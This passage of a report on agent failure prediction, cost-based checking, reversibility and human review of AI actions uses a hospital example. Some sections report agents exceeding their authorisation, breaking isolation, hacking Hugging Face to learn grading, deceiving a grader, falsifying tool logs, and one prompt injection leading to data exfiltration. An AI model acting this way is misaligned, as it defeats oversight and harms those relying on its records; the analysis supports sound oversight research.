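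This evidence is indirect. Steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the task, when the agent has gathered more information, and the experiment didn't test whether preventing agents from switching makes their early confidence more accurate.

### Intervening midway or retrying at the end

The table shows the results of predicting failure for every run whose confidence is below a threshold, averaged over the models and benchmarks. Of all runs, 62% failed.

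| Point in the run | Threshold | Flagged runs that fail | Failing runs that get flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 0.8 | 68% | 62% |
| Halfway | 0.9 | 64% | 96% |
| End | 0.8 | 95% | 46% |
| End | 0.9 | 88% | 76% |

Halfway through, flagged runs fail hardly more often than runs picked at random. At the end, a flag is good evidence of failure.

Li and colleagues then compared two ways of using the scores. One makes the agent stop and reconsider whenever its confidence falls below 0.8 during a run. The other lets it finish, and restarts the task if the final confidence is below 0.9, telling the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. With two models on all three benchmarks, restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps. Restarting also gives the agent a fresh conversation and rules out one answer, so the result supports this way of retrying but doesn't show how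 much of the gain comes from waiting.

### Overconfidence late in a run

Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step for the probability that the whole task would succeed. To judge these forecasts, they proposed the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, which is the ordinary expected calibration error computed on the forecasts from all steps together. A bin can mix early and late steps, so forecasts that are too low early and too high late can cancel out, as in the earlier example of admissions at steps 2 and 10.

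Early and late errors offset each other when Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, in at most six steps. The pooled error was 0.125, but the average forecast was 17 percentage points below the success rate at the first step and 32 points above it at the sixth. A standard statistical correction, fitted to all steps together, cut the pooled error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

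The table shows the average forecast minus the actual success rate in all four configurations. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, "early" means the first ten steps and "late" means the last ten of a possible 50.

| Agent and task | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −0.12 | +0.42 |
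| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | +0.30 | +0.83 |

The late figure for Gemini is based on only 13 forecasts, but the direction is the same in every case. This is partly because easy tasks finish early. With Qwen2.5-32B, 77% of the runs that took three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the sixth. An agent that never changed its forecast would therefore become overconfident as the run went on. The hospital should be more doubtful about an admission that is still unfinished after many steps, even if the assistant sounds as sure as before.

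### Counting steps

If long runs usually fail, the number of steps taken so far can serve as a score. In ALFWorld, a simple regression on the step count had an AUROC of 0.76 with Qwen and 0.77 with Llama, pooled over all steps. The agents' own forecasts had AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.29, so Llama's were worse than chance. The step count helped much less on HotpotQA, where most runs are short. Its AUROC with Qwen was 0.56, slightly below the 0.59 of the agent's forecast. With Gemini, the step count was no better than chance, and the agent's own forecasts ranked runs better.

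In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) likewise trace much of the reported performance of failure detectors to patterns such as failing runs being longer. A new score should therefore have to beat the step count. But the step count can't identify which runs are doubtful at a given step, because they all have the same count. Its high AUROC comes from comparing late steps with early ones, so a second test should compare different runs at the same step.

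### When tasks go wrong

In ALFWorld runs that contained a mistake, the first one came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. The agents were confident in that action, with average scores of 0.86 and 0.84. At most one in ten of these runs succeeded. When the first mistake came early in the run, only 3% of Qwen's runs and 6% of Llama's succeeded.

A first mistake doesn't always decide the outcome, so Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured the chance of success directly. They took 47 failed runs by a coding agent, restored the state at various steps and let the agent continue from each one many times. The largest drop in its chance of success typically came 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, the drop came no later than the agent's first change to the code, often when the agent settled on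 a wrong diagnosis. The point of no return, after which success was very unlikely, typically came six steps after the drop.

A run therefore often has a short period in which a warning could help, but reading the transcript is a poor way to find it. When four language models tried to identify the first mistake in each run, only 7 of their 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. Measuring the drop took about 330 continuations per run, which is far too many for a live system.

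### Evidence that early warning can work

Li and colleagues also report better results on TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line. Halfway through, the stated confidence of three models had an AUROC of 0.66–0.78. Commands can change files, so an agent can't drop an approach as easily as it can drop a web search, and only half of these runs contained a switch of approach. On BrowseComp, a second model checked one model's runs for signs such as repeated failed searches. Its halfway AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence was better, at 0.93 compared with 0.81.

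Coding tasks don't always give such a signal. When Kaddour and colleagues had models review partly finished software repairs, the AUROC at the halfway point was 0.51 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.64 for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude's estimates fell during 97% of the runs, but by similar amounts whether the repair eventually succeeded or failed.

Records of an agent's behaviour look more promising. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) combined signs of trouble, such as loops and failed clicks, with the consistency of repeated decisions. Across five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.65–0.85, compared with 0.54–0.69 for stated confidence. But the score was meant to detect whether the agent had already made a critical mistake that it never corrected. Detecting this during the run can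 save later steps, but it comes too late if the mistake was placing a harmful order.

*TRACER* (2026) reports that its score typically crossed the failure threshold within the first 3–13% of a customer-service run with two Gemini 2.5 models, while other scores often took 25–60% of the run. An early alarm is useful only if it is rare in successful runs, so readers also need a false-alarm rate to interpret these times.

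*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to read a coding agent's last eight steps and stop runs that look likely to fail. With the share of successful runs stopped by mistake limited in advance to about 5%, the model caught 23–35% of failing runs across four agents and saved 15–20% of all tokens. Stopping runs by step count alone saved 10–12%. The model is useful for saving computation, but it flags no runs in the first 20 steps and misses most failures.

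### Hard tasks and failing runs

Some apparent early warnings only identify hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent tried two software tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Scoring each run by its task's failure rate gives an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, but 0.5 within either task, because all ten runs of a task get the same score.

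They therefore compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. For three Llama models, predictors based on the run so far had an AUROC of 0.52 after two turns, 0.54 after five and 0.65 after twenty. For a stronger coding model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 throughout. In simulations with a limited token budget, stopping runs after five turns was worthwhile only if the AUROC was 0.84 or higher.

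They also warn against checking scores at a fraction of the run, such as 25%, because nobody knows the final length while an agent is still working. Checking scores this way raised one predictor's AUROC from 0.57 to 0.63. Li and colleagues report results at the halfway point, which a live system can't identify either, and they pool questions of different difficulty.

A score that measures only how hard a task is could still help the hospital decide which patients with complicated drug lists need a pharmacist before the assistant starts. But it wouldn't help identify which of two similar admissions was going wrong.

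### Answers and side effects

Suppose the doctor asks the assistant to research whether a new antibiotic is safe with methotrexate. The assistant may follow several false leads, but these waste only time and computation. Harm becomes possible when the doctor reads the answer, so the hospital can wait for the final confidence score, which is the most informative one. The hospital should use that score to rank answers, not as a probability, because the expected calibration error in Li and colleagues' experiments was still 0.34 at the end of a run.

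An admission is different because the assistant enters orders throughout the stay. A reliable score at discharge comes too late to prevent harm from doses already given, and an early forecast for the whole admission is too weak to use in deciding which orders to allow. Each order therefore needs its own check before it takes effect.

The hospital can also change when the assistant submits its orders. If the assistant finishes reading the records and drafts all its orders before submitting any, it will have made most of its changes of direction by the time it states its confidence. The pharmacist could then check the complete draft, including the five identical morning doses, before the patient has taken any of them.

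## Severity, reversibility and harms that come without uncertainty

A pharmacist who checks every order spends most of that time on orders that are correct or whose errors would do little harm. Whether a check is worth making depends on how likely an error is and how harmful it would be.

### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that a unit is wrong, L the loss if a wrong unit goes through, and c the cost of checking it. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. A check that catches every error removes this loss and costs c, so the hospital should check when

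p × L > c, or equivalently p > c/L.

Suppose a check costs $5. If an error would cost $20, the check is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 25%. If an error would cost $200,000, the threshold is one in 40,000. If the check catches only half of the errors, both thresholds double.

The table applies the rule to three items from the invented admission.

| Item | Chance that it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Worth a $5 check? |
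|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor's phone number in the summary | 20% | $20 | $4 | No |
| Order for a skin cream | 4% | $100 | $4 | No |
| Order for weekly methotrexate | 0.1% | $200,000 | $200 | Yes |

A pharmacist who checked the items from most to least uncertain would reach the methotrexate last, although it is the only one worth checking.

The loss also depends on how the item is wrong. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure of each of two orders. In the first, the remaining 5% is the chance that the brand is wrong, which would cost $20, so the expected loss is $1. In the second, there is a 4.9% chance that the brand is wrong and a 0.1% chance that a drug ordered daily should be weekly, which would cost $200,000. The expected loss for the second order is about $201, although both orders have the same confidence score.

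### Showing that errors are rare enough

To leave a group of high-risk orders unchecked, the hospital needs evidence that fewer than one in 40,000 are wrong. If the true rate were exactly one in 40,000, the chance of finding no errors in n orders would be (1 − 1/40,000)ⁿ. This falls to 5% at about 120,000 orders, so the hospital would need that many error-free orders to be 95% confident. A single error would raise the number needed to about 190,000. The orders must also come from the group that the hospital plans to leave unchecked, and someone has to confirm that each one was right.

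Most of the experiments described so far used hundreds or thousands of cases. After 500 error-free orders, the error rate could still be as high as 0.6%. If each error costs $200,000, that rate would mean an expected loss of $1,200 per order.

When errors are very expensive, even a score that ranks medication orders well by risk may not justify skipping checks on the low-risk ones. Suppose 1% of orders are wrong, and the score places 99% of the wrong ones in the riskiest tenth. Among the other nine tenths, about one order in 9,000 is still wrong. At $200,000 per error, those mistakes cost about $22 per order on average, so a $5 check is still worthwhile for every order. The pharmacist can still use the score to decide which orders to check first.

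For such orders, the hospital would do better to make checking easier. A program that compares each methotrexate order with the weekly schedule takes almost no effort to run, so it can check every order, however confident the assistant is.

### Grading the harm of an error

The rule needs an estimate of the loss, and several recent medical studies had experts grade harm separately from correctness. The most detailed, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), graded the severity of harm for individual actions. It listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take across 100 cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 meant that omitting the action could cause severe harm, a 1 meant that taking it could, and 4 to 6 meant that its value was uncertain.

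If doctors had followed the advice of the AI systems tested, the errors could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and uncertainty scores for the claims in an answer don't cover what the answer leaves out.

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) examined a task closer to the hospital example, in which an open model, gpt-oss-120b, reviewed the medication records of 277 patients in north-west England. The model identified every problem and proposed the right response for only 46.9% of patients. An experienced clinician then graded the harm that each failure could cause if staff followed the advice without further review. The clinician expected no harm from 48.3% of the failures, mild harm from 43.5% and moderate harm from 7.5%,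 and judged that one failure could cause severe harm. Overconfidence in uncertain situations was one of five causes of failure. Mistakes in applying knowledge to a patient's circumstances outnumbered factual errors by six to one.

Most of these failures would therefore have done little or no harm, but the expected loss could still be large. Wu and colleagues give mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. With those weights, the moderate failures in the medication study would make up about half of the total harm and the severe one about a seventh. If a severe error counted 10,000 times as much as a mild one, the ratio between the $200,000 and $20 losses above, that single failure would make up nearly all of the harm. Wu and colleagues chose their weights because they kept the ranking of AI systems stable, not because they matched measured losses, so the weights are suitable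 for comparing systems but not for calculating a threshold.

Experts also agree less about severity than about correctness. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), agreement between raters was 0.86 for accuracy, 0.60 for whether an answer was harmful and 0.37 for how severe the harm was, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) reports agreement of 0.84 on harm, but it uses a different statistic, so the figures are not directly comparable. Clinicians in that study reviewed answers that models gave after reading false information. They classed 38.2% as worst cases and another 46.1% as wrong but with low or moderate potential for harm, a difference that a count of wrong answers would not show.

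The way a study settles disagreements between raters can also hide severe risks. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three raters did, and otherwise moved it down a level. That protects a benchmark from one rater's unusual opinion. A hospital deciding what to check might instead use the worst rating.

Experts can grade the severity of actions before any model proposes them. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians graded 246 wrong next steps on a scale from mild harm to death, so that the researchers could see how severe the errors were that models tend to repeat. A hospital could grade each type of order once and look up the grade whenever the assistant proposes an order of that type.

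A claim has no direct effect on a patient, so its severity depends on the action it might lead to. If there is a 50% chance that the doctor will prescribe from the summary without checking the record, a false claim about the methotrexate interval has half the expected loss of a wrong order.

### Scoring severity automatically

Expert grading is slow, and Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried to estimate risk from the wording of an answer. The method looks for phrases that give treatment instructions, forbid something, state a dose, urge or discourage emergency care, name a high-risk drug, or express unjustified certainty. Each phrase has a weight that Doshi set by hand. The score is

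(sum of the weights of the phrases found) ÷ (1 + log(1 + number of tokens)).

Doshi tested three sizes of FLAN-T5, an older family of small models, on 200 invented patient questions. The smallest model gave treatment instructions in 13.5% of its answers, the middle one in 2.5% and the largest in 31.0%. They used phrases about urgency in 0.5%, 2.0% and 33.5% of answers, respectively. Scores rose substantially when the prompt invited advice on managing a condition.

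Advice with a high score can still be correct, since a patient with chest tightness may well need to hear "go to the emergency room". Doshi states that the score doesn't measure correctness. The score is closer to a rough estimate of L, which the hospital would still have to combine with a probability of error.

The formula also has the dilution problem described earlier for token scores. An answer containing phrases with a total weight of 5 scores 1.47 if it has 10 tokens and 0.79 if it has 200, although the patient would receive the same instruction. "Take methotrexate daily" and "take methotrexate weekly" would also get the same score unless the two intervals had different weights.

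Severity can also enter as a limit on what a system may output. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, gives each kind of error k a weight w_k and adds up the weights of the errors in an answer to get its cost C. The system may answer only if

P(C > τ) ≤ ε,

where τ is the highest tolerable cost and ε is the highest tolerable chance of exceeding it. The hospital could give a wrong phone number a weight of 1 and a wrong dosing interval a weight of 1,000, and set τ at 100. The system could then tolerate a wrong phone number, but would have to keep the chance of a wrong interval below ε.

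To test the limit, the system samples answers to the same prompt, has a checker mark each one, and stops when it has enough evidence. This is impractical for very small risks. For ε = 1/40,000 and 95% confidence, the paper's formula would require nearly six billion error-free answers, because its margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples.

Mohandas proposes the severity limit but doesn't test it. The experiments weight all errors equally and allow up to 40% of answers to be wrong. Mohandas also reports that easy questions were approved after an average of 9.3 samples, although the printed formula requires at least 17.

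### Reversibility

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier situation before the harm occurs, at a reasonable cost. Let r be the chance that someone notices an error and undoes it in time, U the cost of undoing it, and H the harm if nobody does. The loss from an error is then

L = r × U + (1 − r) × H.

Suppose the assistant proposes an injection for immediate use and a tablet for tomorrow morning. Each has a 1% chance of being wrong, and an error that reaches the patient would do $20,000 of harm. Nobody can take back the injection, so its expected loss is 1% of $20,000, or $200. If the ward would notice 99% of wrong tablet orders overnight and cancel them for $10 each, the average loss from a wrong tablet order is about $210, and the tablet's expected loss is 1% of that, or $2.10. A $5 check is therefore worthwhile for the injection but not for the tablet.

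The result depends heavily on r. If the ward notices only 90% of wrong tablet orders, the expected loss rises to about $20 and the check becomes worthwhile. An action with a cancel button is reversible only if someone realises in time that it needs cancelling. A mistaken order for daily methotrexate takes seconds to cancel, but the patient may have taken five tablets before anyone looks at the order. Emailing a patient's record to the wrong address also looks reversible on screen, but deleting the sent message doesn't remove the recipient's copy.

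Lin and colleagues warn that agents can make confident, irreversible mistakes early, before a checker can catch them. Holding orders as drafts, as suggested earlier, reduces this risk even if no uncertainty score improves, because it increases r by giving staff more time to notice errors.

Waiting can also cause harm, and an untreated infection may be as hard to reverse as a wrong dose. Wu and colleagues included doing nothing as an option and found that it could have caused severe harm in 37% of their cases, a higher rate than for any AI system they tested. Any estimate of a check's drawbacks should therefore include the harm from delay as well as the pharmacist's time.

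### Overconfidence after a search

The cost threshold fails if p is too low, and searching for evidence can make an agent more confident in a wrong answer. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with a prompt to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning to use the tool. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a program that runs code for maths problems. The table gives the model's average confidence in its wrong answers on questions it got wrong in all three settings.

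| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

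Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because search results are noisy and can seem to support a wrong answer, whereas running a program gives definite feedback.

This change is large enough to make the cost threshold miss a wrong answer. In the HotpotQA figures, the stated chance of error on a wrong answer falls from 14% without search to 3% after training. If an error would cost $100, the expected loss falls from $14 to $3. The hospital would therefore pay for a $5 check in the first case but not in the second, although the answer is wrong in both.

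The experiment used one small model and tested each tool on a different kind of question, so the subject matter may explain part of the difference. The model was still overconfident when it used code, and its confidence in its wrong answers never fell below 0.86. Search can also help. *TimeSeek* (2026), which tested agents that forecast events, found that search improved results on economics and sports but often made no difference or made them worse on politics and science. The paper also cites earlier work in which search improved calibration on general questions.

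Training can correct some of the overconfidence. Xuan and colleagues rewarded correct answers more when the model was confident and penalised confident wrong answers. They also made sure a wrong answer never earned as much as a right one, so the model could not score better by giving a wrong answer with low confidence. Across three small models, the calibration error of search agents fell by up to 68%.

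Such training doesn't help when the source is wrong, as with the miscopied record described earlier. The assistant's confidence may even rise with each copy of the mistake it finds.

### Confident actions that nobody authorised

An uncertainty score usually estimates whether an action is correct or will achieve its goal, not whether the agent has permission to take it. Suppose the doctor asks the assistant to restart methotrexate, and the assistant also stops the patient's sleeping tablets because it judges them unnecessary. It may be right about the tablets and 99% sure of its order to stop them, but nobody asked it to change them.

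In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, managed to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most seem to have wanted information about how the test was graded.

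Many of these agents knew that the break-in was outside their task. Some wrote in their reasoning that the user had authorised only the test's own target, and some asked whether taking part was ethical. These concerns rarely limited what the agents did, though one decided not to join and another avoided the most damaging actions. None tried to alert a human, and METR found only three to six that considered it.

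METR's case shows that an agent can recognise an action as unauthorised and take it anyway. A perfectly calibrated estimate of whether the action would work wouldn't have addressed that. METR didn't measure uncertainty scores, so the case doesn't test how a particular score would have performed. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and warns that these agents made mistakes.

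According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of agents' reasoning, the tools they access and the actions they take. But METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own tool use in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small tests. A trajectory score calculated from such a record could look reassuring only because the record is false.

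Including authorisation in the cost rule doesn't work well. If the order to stop the sleeping tablets has a 1% chance of being medically wrong and an error would cost $100, the expected loss is $1 and the order goes through without a check, even though it is certain to be unauthorised. A program should compare the order with the doctor's request and hold it if the request doesn't cover it, however confident the assistant is.

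### Harmless steps that add up

Steps that are each permitted can still be unacceptable in combination. Suppose a hospital requires a manager to approve any payment above $1,000, and a purchasing agent pays the same supplier $900 ten times in one day. Each payment is within the limit and may be correct, but together they total $9,000 that no manager approved.

The five morning doses of methotrexate have the same structure. Grading the severity of "one 15 mg tablet" can't show the harm, so the hospital has to grade the situation that giving the tablet would create, for example by adding up the doses over seven days before allowing another.

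Limits on totals catch only the combinations that someone anticipated. They also have to cover everyone who contributes to the total. If two assistants each order one weekly tablet for the same patient, neither exceeds the limit in its own record.

The Hugging Face case shows how this can happen on a large scale. The agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, and METR concludes that they achieved things a single agent probably could not have, even over a long run. A monitor that scored each agent's trajectory separately could miss what the group was doing.

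### Agents that share a mistake

Agreement among several agents can look like low uncertainty even when they have all made the same mistake. The agents in the OpenAI test concluded from a paper about the test that an automated grader would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. The agents had found a way to work out the required answers within hours, and could have passed by submitting them. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the grader they expected, and that effort led to the break-in.

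Adding more agents of the same kind gives little protection against such errors. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.5, the average opinion of 1,200 agents is only about as reliable as the average of two independent agents. The correlation may be even higher among agents that run on the same model and read the same document.

Using different models helps somewhat. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the severity-weighted score was 2.6 percentage points higher when one company's model reviewed advice from another company's model than when a model reviewed its own advice. The choice of final reviewer mattered more. Different models can still be misled by the same source, such as the family doctor's letter.

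### Keeping the assessments separate

The hospital can apply these checks to each order in a fixed sequence. A program first compares the order with the doctor's request and holds any order the request doesn't cover. It then looks up the order's severity, taking into account the doses already given and how long staff would have to cancel it. Last, it uses the probability of error to decide whether a check is worthwhile. If the possible loss is so large that the hospital can't show errors are rare enough, the order gets a check regardless of confidence.

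The permission and the severity grade should come from outside the assistant. If the assistant opened a leukaemia patient's record by mistake, as in the earlier example, it would grade an order for daily methotrexate as routine treatment. But if pharmacists had marked methotrexate as a high-risk drug on a separate list, the order would still go to a pharmacist, because the list doesn't depend on which record the assistant opened.

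## Acting on a score through intervention and human review

A score prevents harm only if someone acts on it. The hospital could have a program interrupt the assistant, hand the task to a stronger model or ask a pharmacist to decide. Each of these can fail to help or even spoil work that was going well.

### Intervention advantage

Suppose two admissions each have a 40% chance of going wrong. In the first, the assistant is unsure of the methotrexate interval, and a pharmacist would cut the risk to 5% by checking the arthritis clinic's file. In the second, the clinic's records are unavailable until Monday, so the pharmacist would know little more than the assistant and would cut the risk only to 38%. If a failure costs $100 and the pharmacist's time costs $5, the pharmacist's review saves a net $30 on average in the first case and loses $3 in the second.

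This expected gain is the intervention advantage. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define it for an intervention i at a point h in a run as

τᵢ(h) = Qᵢ(h) − Q_continue(h),

where Q is the expected value of the outcome after each choice, including its costs. A failure score describes only what happens if the agent continues, so it can't show whether intervening would do any better. Two equally risky runs can also differ in how easily someone could undo the error. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file with emailing the wrong person.

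Better calibration doesn't solve this, because two runs with the same score before the correction still have the same score after it.

Zhang and colleagues measured the problem in ALFWorld, the simulated household. They restored the simulation to the same point several times and tried each available choice: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, or quitting. When the estimated risk of failure from a trained score was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions based on it.

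The team then trained the same kind of predictor on the same information, but to predict the value of intervening instead of predicting failure. The average shortfall from the best available choice dropped from 0.51 to 0.09.

In a further test on 300 new tasks, controllers could hand a task over to GPT-5.4 or quit. A controller based on the risk of failure handed over 48% of the tasks, and 37% succeeded. One trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over 35%, and 45% succeeded. Handing over every task gave a success rate of 40%. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of better quitting from that of better handovers.

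The gains were much smaller on three other benchmarks, and on HotpotQA the margin of error included zero. The gain on GSM8K's maths problems was probably small because the intervention was weak, with the same model checking its own answer. The method also requires data on what would have happened after each choice, so the hospital would again need a test copy of its systems.

### When intervention lowers the success rate

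Interrupting an agent can ruin a run that would have succeeded, as Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small critic model to predict from a partial run whether an agent would fail. Its AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.94. When the critic predicted failure with enough confidence, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or carried out the action and added a warning.

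On HotpotQA, undoing actions lowered the MiniMax-M2.1 agent's success rate from 64% to 38%. On the harder GAIA tasks, it lost at least 30 percentage points under every version of the intervention. Other agents were less sensitive. With the best version for each, GLM-4.7 did as well on HotpotQA as it did without the critic, and Qwen-3-8B lost about 2 points.

Whether intervention raises the success rate depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of runs that fail without it, r the share of those bad runs that it recovers, and d the share of good runs that it disrupts. The change in the success rate is

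p × r − (1 − p) × d.

This is positive when p × r is greater than d − p × d. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (r + d) > d, so intervention helps only if

p > d/(r + d).

Vasudev and colleagues estimated these numbers in a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks. Intervention recovered 12% of the bad runs and disrupted 56% of the good ones, so the threshold was 0.56/0.68, or about 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time without intervention, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points.

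The pilot's best gain was 4.7 points, but this doesn't test the formula, because r and d came from the same runs. The full evaluation on 202 tasks is a better test, and its best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points. The disruption rate is also uncertain, because an agent that fails 89% of the time completes only five or six of 50 tasks.

Most agents in use fail less often than that. If 5% of the hospital's admissions go wrong and intervention recovers 60% of those, intervention raises the success rate only if it disrupts fewer than about 3% of the admissions that would have gone well.

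A more accurate critic would have helped only a little. On HotpotQA, the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer and then abandoned it. Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 57% of tasks with no intervention, 51% with the critic, and 49% with random interventions at the same rate as the critic's. Even a perfect critic that interrupted only failing runs would have raised success rates by 4–8 points across the three agents. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have raised them by 7–11 points.

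The study measured completed tasks, not harm prevented. If an interruption makes the assistant abandon a good admission, the study's method would count a failure, but the ward could finish the paperwork by hand. To allow for this, let H be the harm from a bad run and D the cost of disrupting a good one. Intervention is then worthwhile if

p > dD/(rH + dD).

With the pilot's values for r and d, the threshold falls from 82% to about 1.2% when the harm is $200,000 and the disruption cost is $500. So an intervention that lowers the success rate can be worthwhile if it stops severe errors. But the hospital would have to measure r again, as the share of harmful errors that the intervention stops.

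### Approval fatigue

Many systems intervene by asking a person for permission. Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. That rate doesn't prove inattention, because a careful reviewer would also approve 93% of requests if only 7% were bad.

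Their own study gives more direct evidence. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may be worse.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what fatigue could do to a safety check. A program gives each proposed action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold to a human reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action at first. After C reviews, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%:

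chance of catching a dangerous action after n reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

With a capacity C of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions after 45 reviews and only 20% after 65. Dangerous actions can go through either because the program escalates too little and no one reviews them, or because it escalates too much and a tired reviewer approves them. The table gives the simulated results.

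| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the program escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Only the risk scores behind this simulation were measured. A set of rules and a language model scored 125 actions by coding agents, which Turan chose to be difficult and labelled by hand. The scores were so poor that catching every dangerous action would have meant escalating nearly every safe one too. Turan also reports only moderate agreement (0.52, where 1 is perfect) among three "reviewers" about which actions were risky, but the reviewers were a language model playing different roles.

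Turan acknowledges that the harm from escalating too much follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The curve also doesn't include any recovery after rest. A hospital therefore can't use the simulation to determine how many orders a pharmacist can safely check, though the simulation gives it a reason to find out.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, attacks that came after 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time when a cautious program escalated 88% of routine actions. When a program escalated 26% of them, the reviewer stayed alert until there had been about 100 harmless actions.

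### Bad approvals without fatigue

People also approve bad requests when there are few of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

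One group of participants decided on every action and blocked 59.6% of the seven bad ones. They spent about 142 seconds in total, or 8 seconds per action. In a second group, a language model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant, including all seven bad ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the bad actions.

A third group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, and approved two thirds of the excessive actions the system asked about. The rules cut requests from 18 to about 11, so this group should have done better if fatigue were the main cause of bad approvals.

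Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. In the first group, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many people would welcome. Yan also added participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. Still, the results suggest that asking less often isn't enough, and that people also need help seeing why a request is wrong.

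### What a reviewer needs to see

The hospital could ask a pharmacist to review each order, the assistant's plan, its progress at checkpoints or the finished work. The table summarises what the pharmacist would need for each kind of review.

| Point of review | What the pharmacist needs to see | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | The exact order, the doctor's request and the combined effect with earlier orders | Too many requests for careful reading |
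| Plan | Every intended order with its date, the total doses and the facts the plan relies on | The assistant departs from the plan |
| Checkpoint | Everything that has changed since the last check, and what comes next | Harm occurs between checks |
| Finished result | A complete record of changes that doesn't depend on the assistant's account | The harm has already happened |

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a document leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a person who reviews each action can recognise the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

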